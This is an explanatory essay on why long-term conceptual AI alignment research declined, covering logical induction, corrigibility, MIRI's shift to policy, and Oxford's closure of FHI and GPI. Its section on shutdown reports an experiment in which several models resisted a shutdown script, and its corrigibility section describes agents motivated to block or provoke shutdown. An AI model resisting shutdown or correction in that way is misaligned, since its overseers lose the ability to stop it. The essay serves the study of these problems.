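# The decline of long-term conceptual research on AI alignment, and its causes

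## What is conceptual alignment research, and why can it go years without results to show?

AI alignment is the field of research on how to make AI systems do what people want. Most of this research today is experimental. Researchers train or prompt an existing model and measure its behaviour. In a smaller branch, conceptual alignment research, they try to define and clarify the problems themselves, mainly through argument and mathematics. For example, they study what it means for a machine to have a goal, or when one agent can safely hand work to another. Researchers in agent foundations, the most mathematical part of this branch, seek a general theory of how agents reason, make decisions, trust the successors they build and accept correction.

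Three institutions housed much of this work, or work close to it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran the best-known agent foundations programme until 2024. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a group at Oxford University under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied large-scale risks to humanity, including AI, until the university closed it in 2024. Philosophers and economists at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) studied how to do the most good with limited resources until Oxford closed it in 2025. Any account of these closures has to consider that such work can go on for years without producing anything an outsider would recognise as progress.

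### Two ways to study an off switch

The difference between experimental and conceptual work is easiest to see in how each approaches the question of whether an AI system would let people switch it off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer more problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to shut down. Thorstad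 doubts that we can learn much about catastrophic cases from these results, but the experiment did produce a measurement that a second team could revise by rerunning the test.

A conceptual researcher asks instead whether any coherent set of goals would leave a very capable agent with no reason to interfere with the same switch. Answering that need not involve any present model. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) describes his working days as reading maths books, pacing around and trying to formulate and prove theorems. He finds it hard even to imagine how an experiment would help, since the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet. A commenter on the essay, who claimed to be an outsider to AI safety, objected that humans and current models are already agents of a sort, and that nobody should trust a theory of agents that makes no predictions about either. The objection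 is serious, and it also describes a practical problem, because researchers whose theory makes no such predictions have nothing to report while they develop it.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith uses "conceptual" only for research that neither experiments nor formal methods can check, where people have to rely on "just thinking about it". He groups mathematics with normal science because mathematicians have strong methods for checking proofs. The wider sense of the term, which includes mathematics, fits MIRI better, since so much of its output was theorems. But checking a proof shows only that the theorem follows from the definitions. Researchers must judge separately whether those definitions capture what matters about a future AI system, and Altair concedes that the field is still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones.

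### Logical induction

MIRI's best-documented case of a long silence that ended in a result concerns how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, listed this "logical uncertainty" among the field's main topics. An AI system that reasons about software, including software it might write, cannot run every program to see what happens, so it has to guess. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know what guessing well would mean.

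Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about the result of a calculation that hasn't been done. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 87,653rd digit of π as an example. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" follows from arithmetic alone, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability forbid giving a statement less credence than something that implies it. So a perfect Bayesian reasoner (one who follows those laws exactly) must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated anything. Someone who has not done the calculation would sensibly answer "about 10%", but the theory rules that out.

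"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement becomes a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 50%. The reasoner sets the prices each day, while a slow process proves theorems one after another. Traders can buy and sell at those prices using any strategy that a computer can generate in polynomial time, which means roughly that the computing time grows at a manageable rate. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a finite amount.

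In the long run, this condition forces the prices to respect both statistical patterns and logical relations, often well before anyone has a proof. If the prices kept putting 30% on "this digit is a 7" when only a tenth of such digits are, a trader could grow rich by repeatedly selling those shares. If two statements exclude each other and their prices add up to more than a dollar, a trader can profit by selling both. *New paper* (2016), MIRI's announcement of the result, gives the example of a mathematician like Ramanujan, whose conjectures were hard to prove but kept turning out true. A logical inductor that observed this record would learn to give the next conjecture a high probability.

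Garrabrant and colleagues also showed how to compute such prices. For any trader, there are prices at which that trader makes no trades. Their algorithm therefore combines more and more traders into a single "supertrader" and each day sets prices at which it makes no trades. The researchers had collected seventeen properties that earlier writers wanted in a good reasoner, and the algorithm has twelve of them. They designed it for only two (that a computer can run it, and that no one can exploit it in practice) and proved that the other ten follow. But the algorithm is extremely slow, and they called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

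*Logical Induction* traces the problem back at least to a 1950 book by the statistician I. J. Good, 66 years before it was solved. The work that solved it took about three years, by the account Garrabrant gives in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. He began in 2013 with a proposal for combining inconsistent probabilities, but in 2014 he and a collaborator, Abram Demski, decided it was bad and dropped it. He then tried to pass a narrower test, the "Benford test", which requires an algorithm to give the right odds on facts that look random, such as the first digit of an enormous number. After six months of failed attempts, he found an algorithm that passed in March 2015, though he thought it "really hacky and ugly". It did well on random-looking facts, while Demski's algorithm settled into logically consistent beliefs in the long run, and Garrabrant spent most of the following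 year trying to get both properties at once. In February 2016, while walking to work, he saw that both were special cases of a market that no gambler can beat. He and his colleague Jessica Taylor proved the core of the theorem that same day.

An outsider would have seen much less. In January 2015, MIRI's *New report* (2015) stated that no satisfactory theory of the subject existed. Fifteen months later, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) described one algorithm for logical patterns and another for statistical ones, and warned that the two solutions "appear quite difficult to reconcile". By Garrabrant's dates, he and his colleagues had reconciled them two months earlier. They spent about half a year cleaning up the theory, and for much of that time they were unsure whether to make it public. A determined reader could have guessed from Garrabrant's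 posts on a specialist forum that there was progress, but not from the announcements alone.

Attention came quickly once there was a paper. MIRI announced it on 12 September 2016, and a week later *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) explained it to readers of a mathematics blog. A short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), appeared the next year in the proceedings of TARK, a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge.

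### Corrigibility

Other problems on the same agenda, such as corrigibility, have not ended this way. An agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, including being switched off. Armstrong had worked on a version of the problem at FHI years earlier. His *Utility indifference* (2010) starts from a guard with a finger on a detonator and considers making the AI indifferent to the detonation, so that it has no motive to seize the controls. He and three MIRI researchers later wrote a fuller treatment, which they released in October 2014 (MIRI, *New paper*, 2014) and presented at a workshop of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in January 2015.

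*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) reduced the problem to an agent with a shutdown button and listed five requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should have no incentive to prevent the press or to cause it. Any successors or subsystems it builds should also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should do its normal task.

The obvious design gives the agent one utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) for its normal task, U_N, and another for shutting down, U_S, which takes over if someone presses the button. The trouble is the exchange rate between them. If shutting down scores too low, the agent gains by protecting itself from the button. If it scores too high, the agent gains by provoking people into pressing it. Utility indifference, the technique that Armstrong had developed, adds a correction to the shutdown score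 for each possible first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | button not pressed; a] − E[U_S | button pressed; a]

Here E is the expected value. The correction makes the two branches equally attractive, so the agent ordinarily won't sacrifice anything to influence which one occurs.

The design still fails. Because the correction compensates the agent for whatever it would lose in a shutdown, the agent will not go to any trouble to make sure that the machines it builds can also be stopped. It also acts as if nobody will ever press the button, which can give it an incentive to shut itself down to avoid bad news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails, so that watching the toss has an expected value of 5. If the agent first builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the only outcome without a press is heads, and the agent calculates an expected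 value of 10. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five requirements and concluded that the problem was "wide open".

Eleven years on, even the problem's status is in dispute. In January 2026 Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proved that an agent can meet all five requirements inside a formal "off-switch game". Instead of merging everything into one score, the method scores deference to the human, keeping the switch working, honesty and caution separately, and each outweighs the ordinary task. The proof holds under stated assumptions, including that the agent learns these scores accurately enough, and it does not show how to get such values into a large model. In September 2026 *Trustworthy Agentic AI* still described building an agent that defers to legitimate authority and resists misuse as an unsolved problem. Thorstad argues that nobody has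 yet shown the catastrophic version of the problem to be hard, and that one line of proposed solutions reduces performance considerably. Whether this decade of work looks like a solution, a stalemate or a misdiagnosis therefore depends on what one takes the problem to be.

### Why silence is hard to read

Research of this kind produces few intermediate results, such as papers, theorems or benchmarks, that outsiders accept as progress. One reason is that researchers spend much of their time working out what the question is. Garrabrant and colleagues said a major obstacle was that nobody knew what would count as a satisfactory solution, which is why people in their area resorted to lists of desirable properties. Another reason is that a partial solution may be worth little. The ugly algorithm of March 2015 mattered mainly because its author could see what was wrong with it.

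From outside, then, slow progress and no progress look alike. In the winter of 2014 Garrabrant had one abandoned proposal and a string of failed attempts at a new one, and a researcher on a hopeless track would have had the same. A funder therefore learns little from a few years without results. Suppose she thinks a group is equally likely to be on a fruitful path or a barren one, and that a fruitful group has a one-in-five chance each year of producing something she can recognise, while a barren group never does. After three years without results, she should still give the group a 34% chance of being on a fruitful path. If the yearly chance is one in twenty, the figure is 46%, barely below the 50% she started with. Ten years without results at one in five would bring it down to about 10%. A lack of results is evidence against a group, but that evidence builds up slowly, and its strength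 depends on how often good work of this kind shows results, which nobody knows.

That rate cannot be estimated from successes alone. Logical induction is an appealing example because it worked, but the commenter who challenged Altair argued that people remember the abstract mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that did not. Another commenter replied that most experiments fail too, and that a few successes, such as Turing's account of computation, can justify many failures. Both are right about the record, but neither offers a way to tell whether a given project will prove useful.

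A steady flow of papers doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment research as a whole could at any moment be mostly correct or mostly incorrect, "and we may be unable to distinguish between the two". Physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, until experiments and a better theory forced them to drop it, but alignment researchers cannot safely run the decisive experiment, which would be to deploy a powerful system and see whether it misbehaves. Funders did try to evaluate the research. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned expert opinions on MIRI's work, published as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

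This ambiguity leaves room for three explanations of the decline. The first is that researchers' working conditions discourage long projects. If researchers have to win a new grant every year or two, and universities hire on publications, then someone who picks a ten-year problem risks running out of money or losing their career before finishing it, and may choose a shorter one. The second is that funders may want progress that people outside the research can recognise and check, and so turn down work they can't judge, whatever its merits. The third is that people who knew the work well, including some who had done it for years, came to think that it was no longer promising, or that it would not produce useful results before powerful AI arrived, and moved to other work.

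## Why did MIRI end its agent foundations research?

MIRI is a good first test of these explanations because its researchers worked under few of the usual pressures. They did not have to publish, and the organisation had about two years' spending in reserve in 2024, when it let its agent foundations team go. The team included Scott Garrabrant, who had led the work on logical induction. It left after a long series of changes in MIRI's direction.

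### The programme that "largely failed"

MIRI changed course several times before it took up agent foundations. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities of people who cared about threats to humanity's survival and about reasoning well. This history comes from MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, which dates its focus on agent foundations from 2013.

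That focus lasted about four years. In 2017, as MIRI noted in its review of that year, its leaders moved their main effort to a new programme that relied much more on hands-on programming. One aim, according to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". Developers train almost all of today's models by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in many small steps to reduce its errors. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, hoped to find a practical basis for AI that people could align and that did not rely on gradient descent. He and his colleagues also looked for kinds of machine thinking whose internal workings people could follow.

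MIRI kept most of this research private. Its staff worried that new ideas could speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, so they made their work "nondisclosed-by-default". The policy freed researchers from having to produce papers, but it left outsiders with very little to judge the programme by.

In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He could not tell whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was flawed. Part of the trouble was that the work was too slow. Soares thought alignment researchers had to succeed before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. If a project was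 too slow for that, he thought they should try something else. Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the work, and others turned to new experiments. MIRI told supporters in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it was looking for "new angles of attack".

Soares applied the phrase "largely failed" to the 2017 programme, not to agent foundations. The two are easily confused, especially as MIRI repeated the phrase in 2024, a few months before the agent foundations team left. When a reader misunderstood Soares, a member of MIRI's staff replied that work on agent foundations was continuing. MIRI named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of 2020. One, Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", treats the boundary between agent and world as something that depends on how one chooses to divide up the situation. The standard model of an agent assumes that this boundary is fixed,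 with observations coming in and actions going out. The other, "infra-Bayesianism" by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, models a reasoner that may not be able to consider the true hypothesis.

In 2020 MIRI's leaders still admired this kind of theory, though it had not been their first priority since 2017. They considered making MIRI "a home to diverse research approaches", which might have suited the agent foundations researchers. Over the next two years they gave the team what MIRI called smaller-scale support. The team stayed the same size, and nobody tried to expand it.

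### The turn to policy

MIRI's leaders spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, talking to other researchers and writing up their views. They were not hopeful, and late in 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone.

In 2023 MIRI settled on a different strategy, which its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, set out in a January 2024 update. MIRI would seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI and explain the danger to a wide audience. It would continue its research, but probably as a lower priority than policy and communications. In May MIRI stated the objective more bluntly, saying that it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide.

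Bourgon gave several reasons. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that developers could reach AGI with few further inventions. Alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, had made little progress compared with what was needed, and most people in the field weren't working on the core difficulties. The public had also been more receptive to warnings about AI than MIRI expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened a US Senate forum by asking attendees, including Bourgon, how likely they thought a doomsday scenario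 was.

One of these reasons, a government's willingness to listen, makes policy work more attractive but is not evidence that a theory of agents is out of reach. MIRI did not expect much from policy either. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan he and his colleagues knew of looked worse.

The notes to the update include a poll from autumn 2023, in which most of MIRI's researchers estimated how long it would be until AGI, using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years, or around 2032, and the mean was 14.6. A majority said less than ten years, but one researcher said 52, which raised the mean considerably. If ten people had answered, for example, the mean of the other nine would have been about 10.4. *The Problem* (2024), a long statement of MIRI's position, later described similar expectations.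 MIRI's staff were uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away.

Nine years may be long enough for theoretical work to produce results. Garrabrant needed about three to get from his first proposal to logical induction, although corrigibility is still in dispute after eleven. One commenter on MIRI's update thought it possible to solve technical alignment, or at least to clear up much of the confusion, within ten years. The commenter estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach and that many of them had started from similar assumptions, so their lack of success was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. Wei Dai, who had been arguing with MIRI about strategy since 2011, thought its leaders had once been overconfident that they could solve the problem quickly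 and were now probably overconfident about how hard it was.

In a post that Dai quoted, Yudkowsky no longer believed that civilisation as it stands would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because its institutions could not tell real alignment research from bogus research. Soares had given a different reason for pessimism in an earlier essay. He regarded alignment as a fairly normal scientific problem, but was less hopeful because nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts. That seems inconsistent with giving up a team that MIRI itself credited with attempting one of the most crucial challenges humanity faces, unless Soares thought the team was taking the wrong approach or had no chance of finishing. By January 2024, he and Yudkowsky shared the more radical view that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They thought humanity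 should first find ways to enhance itself, for example by copying human minds onto computers, and leave the problem to the smarter people who resulted.

Lisa Thiergart, a colleague of Bourgon's at MIRI, disagreed with the new priorities, and Bourgon included the dissent in the notes. Thiergart supported a short-term push for regulation but thought that research was what MIRI did best in the longer run. Thiergart wanted MIRI to do more experimental work, help with safety standards, and provide technical arguments to regulators and AI companies. It would also use its experience with agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks that supported regulation. This plan would have kept more research going at MIRI, but not necessarily the open-ended kind that Garrabrant and his colleagues did.

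### Why not keep the team in case of a pause?

MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), dated 14 June, announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and that its members would continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had originally set up and "sponsored" the team inside the organisation, but that as AI advanced they had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in time. The newsletter also praised the team's "stellar work".

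MIRI's senior leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group with MIRI as its fiscal sponsor. As sponsor, MIRI would have received and administered donations meant specifically for the group. MIRI already had such an arrangement with AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI is likely to develop. The leaders decided that parting ways "made the most sense", and the newsletter contains no further explanation.

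One commenter could see why a group campaigning for a pause would restructure its research, but was surprised that it would refuse to act as fiscal sponsor. The commenter argued that a pause is useful because it gives people more time to do something. If MIRI thought humanity had to solve certain problems before it could safely build advanced AI, it should want people working on them. Even if it hoped to leave the problems to a more intelligent generation, earlier research would give that generation something to build on. Another commenter argued that the value of a delay is its length multiplied by the rate at which researchers gain insight, so a year's delay without any useful research achieves nothing.

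This is a strong objection to MIRI's stated reason. If the only problem with agent foundations was that it would take too long, a successful campaign for a pause would remove that problem. MIRI could hardly reply that a pause was too unlikely to plan for, since its own strategy depended on one.

A MIRI employee replied that the organisation still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. It was open to projects that would be valuable only if a pause happened, as well as to those that would help without one. But its leaders did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to want to keep supporting it themselves, though the employee thought it was better that such work existed. This explanation goes further than the newsletter's remark about timeframes, because it attributes the decision to low expectations of this particular research.

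Other readers saw advantages in a separation. MIRI could take controversial political positions without involving the researchers, who might find it easier to raise money from people who disliked those positions. One commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that this research might be critical and should be ready for when AI systems could help with it. The commenter dropped the letter after talking to the team and concluding that the researchers would be healthier in their own institution, where they could raise their own funds and choose their own agenda, than in an organisation that had no hope for their work.

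### After the team left

No such institution was ready to take them. The commenter who had dropped the open letter spent several weeks advising the researchers on how to form an organisation and trying to find them a fiscal sponsor. This looked likely to work for most of them, but they had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda. In the short term, an umbrella organisation would probably host them as individuals. Another commenter thought this was the right way to begin, since a group formed around a single agenda might stop exploring too early.

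Abram Demski, Garrabrant's old collaborator on logical uncertainty, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had lost much of his research time in the first half of the year to the discussions that led to the team's end, and later to grant applications and looking for work. When he published it on 8 August, he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not found funding. He had decided to stop worrying about money for a while and go back to research.

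Demski planned to continue working on agent foundations, as several people inside and outside MIRI had advised. His main question was when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve the properties that make it safe, or more generally when one intelligence can trust another. In the meantime he opened an account on Patreon, a website where supporters make monthly payments. He did not expect it to become his main income, but he liked the idea of living on money from people who valued his work, without repeatedly justifying it in grant applications. Readers told him to ask for more. One suggested adding a $10,000-a-month option, enough to pay for a full-time researcher, and somebody soon signed up at $500.

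MIRI became mainly a campaigning and policy organisation. In its appeal to donors at the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) said technical research had been its main focus until about 2022. By the time of the appeal, it had a communications team of roughly seven people, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and a team working on how governments could enforce a halt. It still did a small amount of technical alignment research in-house. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that a congressman held the book up in the chambers of Congress.

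The governance researchers explained the reasoning behind the campaign in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They compared four possible paths for the world, including one much like the present and one in which countries sabotage each other's AI projects. They considered the risk of catastrophe unacceptable on every path except the one in which governments build the means to halt dangerous AI development and then use them. They have also drafted a treaty to show how a halt might work. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a daily AI news and commentary service, and mentioned six new governance papers and a newspaper article urging the US government to lead a global halt. In October 2026 MIRI updated a memo that collects statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures in favour of international cooperation on AI.

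Donors have supported the new direction. MIRI's fundraiser in December 2025 raised $3.4 million, including matching funds, against a target of $6 million. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, as MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported. Together these gifts roughly tripled its reserves. At least one person, a former manager of the communications team, has moved in the opposite direction, leaving MIRI around the beginning of 2026 to study alignment theory full time with the researcher John Wentworth. The former manager was soon waiting for the result of a grant application.

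### What was left to drive the decision?

Short grants do not explain why the team ended. MIRI expected to finish 2024 with $16 million, enough for just over two years, and it had not held a fundraiser since 2019. Its leaders did have to watch their spending, because they had expected the reserves to fall below two years of spending by then and were hiring for two new teams. But if the main purpose had been to save money, fiscal sponsorship would have done that, because outside donors would have paid for the research. The grant cycle affected Demski only as the end of the team approached.

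The researchers also did not lose their jobs for failing to publish. Demski felt burned out by highly secretive work at MIRI because it was hard to see how such work would ever affect the world. He also believed that secretive work went significantly more slowly, since researchers who cannot show their work get less feedback, though he noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. If he is right, the freedom not to publish may have contributed to the slow progress that discouraged MIRI's leaders. This applies most clearly to the 2017 programme. Garrabrant, Kosoy and Demski all released agent foundations work in 2020, although MIRI warned that its public output did not represent its research as a whole.

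Pressure from funders is harder to rule out. MIRI described the case for its new strategy as "a lot simpler and less technical", and its leaders thought the strategy might attract money more easily. They also thought it might attract less money, because they did not know how many of the people who had funded alignment research would fund a political campaign. If they had mainly been trying to please their existing donors, they probably would not have taken that risk. Soares also first lost hope in 2020, when MIRI had plenty of money. It received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy alone that year and decided it did not need a winter fundraiser. He had lost hope in the engineering programme, but he and Yudkowsky later made the same complaint about the speed of agent foundations research.

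The remaining explanation is the judgement of MIRI's leaders, and the evidence suggests that timing was not their only doubt. MIRI said publicly that results would not come soon enough. But its leaders were campaigning to buy more time, so if timing had been their only doubt, they would have had good reason to keep the researchers, at least if other people paid for them. Yudkowsky's remark about 30 to 50 years, and the view he shared with Soares that people should become more intelligent before they attempt alignment, explain the refusal much better. On those views, a pause of a decade or two would not make the team's work worth MIRI's support.

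Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and knew its research well, so their opinion deserves more weight than that of a funder who turns down an application she cannot follow. But they had also backed the 2017 programme for three years and could not say afterwards why it failed. Thiergart's dissent and the employee's reply show that some of MIRI's staff did not share their opinion. The team had depended on the two of them for its place at MIRI from the beginning, however, and once they stopped believing in the work, neither the reserves nor the freedom from publishing could protect it.

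## Why did Oxford close the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute?

FHI's director and main donor wanted its research to continue, but the institute was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and could not hire anyone or use a grant without going through the faculty. MIRI's own leaders, by contrast, ended its agent foundations team. The three explanations of the decline concern researchers, their funders and opinions about the work. The host institution is a fourth factor, because it can end research that other people are still willing to fund. GPI, in the same faculty, closed fifteen months after FHI, for reasons that are much less clear.

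### How FHI protected its researchers

Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had given Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), the journalist Tom Ough describes a small group whose members did not have to teach and felt less and less pressure to publish in the usual academic way. Bostrom wanted people who could work on questions that had no clear method yet, and he tried to shield them from distractions.

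FHI's researchers accepted an ugly office and temporary contracts of two or three years. Anders Sandberg, one of the first researchers there, defends the contracts in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Oxford found it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so short contracts let FHI take a chance on unusual candidates and part with those who did not fit. Perhaps 30% of the people it hired were offered an extension. Sandberg thinks the contracts also favoured people who loved the work over careerists. FHI's use of insecure jobs to staff an institute devoted to long-term problems complicates the claim that such jobs drive researchers away from those problems. But Sandberg also concluded that this kind of research needs stability, and that long-term money with few conditions is worth more than a lot of money.

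At first, FHI's few researchers felt "strongly constrained" to produce papers that other academics would recognise. Between November 2005 and July 2007 FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. The researchers did some of this work mainly to satisfy a grant. One member complained at the time that without unrestricted funds they had to chase academic grants and do less relevant research, which private donors might then hold against them. Even in 2013 FHI took on a project for Amlin, a reinsurance company that paid £0.9 million over about three years, on whether insurers were creating a shared risk by all relying on the same catastrophe models. Sandberg considered the work useful but "not a natural fit".

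Funding became much easier to get after 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of AI far more capable than people, became a bestseller. The European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on decisions under deep uncertainty. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the donation behind the larger grant was then the biggest in the faculty's history. According to Sandberg, FHI could now choose its research freely. It grew to around 40 staff just before the pandemic. It had a two-year programme for young researchers and so many visitors that people had to stand in meetings.

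FHI left a large part of the £13.3 million unspent. Sandberg says this was because the faculty at first had limited capacity to process new appointments and then refused to allow them.

### From the freeze to the closure

In late 2020, staff at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) were shocked to learn that they could no longer hire. In its closing statement, FHI attributed the freeze to the faculty and said it also covered fundraising. Ough reports that the hiring ban eased occasionally after negotiation. But an institute whose staff are on two- and three-year contracts will shrink quickly if it cannot replace them, even if nobody is dismissed. By June 2022, FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. Its largest team, which studied how governments and companies should manage AI, had left the university in 2021 and become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

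The restrictions also prevented specific projects at FHI. Jan Kulveit had led a team that forecast the first wave of COVID-19, and a donor offered money to extend the forecasts to the whole world. The university's procedures made the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit wanted to hire software engineers from outside, so the forecasts were never extended.

FHI tried to bypass the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to make the case for more autonomy to Oxford's vice-chancellor. According to staff, the university did not take this well. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned. In a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with colleagues and some allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. The letter reached the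 faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well meant but had set FHI back administratively "by about a year".

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email that Bostrom had sent to a mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. He had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur to describe how others would hear that claim. He released the email himself with an apology that repudiated it. Some of FHI's staff disapproved of the apology. The university suspended Bostrom and forbade him to contact his colleagues while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere, and he returned to his duties.

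The email probably did not cause the closure, because the freeze came more than two years before the email became public. *FHI has shut down yesterday* (2024), a discussion on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), includes a comment from someone who had been consulted in a review of FHI's place in Oxford before the email surfaced. Relations were "already highly dysfunctional" by then, the participant wrote. Bostrom asked the university whether the email had played any part, and says he was told that it had not. Oxford has not contradicted him. The affair probably did make FHI's position worse, since it left the institute without a director for seven months while the university refused to discuss its future with anyone else.

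Senior staff looked for solutions during these years. They considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, appointing a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research, and leaving the university altogether, but staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. Senior staff also negotiated a move to the Faculty of Physics, which never happened. Some suspected the philosophers of sabotaging it, but Ough presents no evidence for this.

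In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew FHI's remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, a researcher, learned that the institute was closing from a university IT worker who wanted his computer back. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. The Guardian's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher* (2024) reported that Bostrom then resigned from Oxford.

### Why relations broke down

FHI's staff say that faculty bureaucracy slowly suffocated the institute. In the best-known example, they had to read and write 308 emails before the faculty released one small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. An administrator jokingly made this amount of work a unit called "the Oxford". Bostrom wanted to hire quickly, work with companies and change direction when the research called for it. He thought the faculty had a different outlook, formed by centuries of replacing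 one teacher of ancient philosophy with another. Several staff told Ough that things got worse after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. Bostrom now wishes he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, thought the philosophers wanted peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the institute wanted "cool ideas that could improve the world". If he is right, FHI did face a demand for legible progress, but from its host rather than its funders. No philosopher from the faculty has publicly confirmed this. The closest evidence is from an academic in another department, who told Ough that the philosophers did not seem to have much regard for the institute.

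Other people blame FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who once managed it, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences were small. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email and travelled without filling in risk assessments. Once they bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty had to pay the monthly bills. In Ough's later book, *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, says that much of FHI's research was poor, and that Bostrom ran the institute autocratically and ignored signs of trouble. She says stubbornness may suit a philosopher but not the head of an institute in a political environment.

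Cremer's criticism is one of the few aimed at the research itself. In the forum discussion, someone else sympathised with Oxford, saying FHI had blurred the line between research and activism, for example by proposing a national institute for biological security. Another person replied that social scientists publish policy recommendations all the time, many of them more controversial.

Sandberg accepts part of the case against FHI. He writes that the institute put too little effort into university politics and made serious mistakes in its messages to other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how people would take them. It also kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. In 2019, FHI staff listed threats to the institute's existence in a shared document and voted on them. Many of the entries were about trouble with the administration. In one, staff warned that too much of FHI's research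 stayed in private documents and so had little influence. That entry got ten votes, and no entry got more than fifteen.

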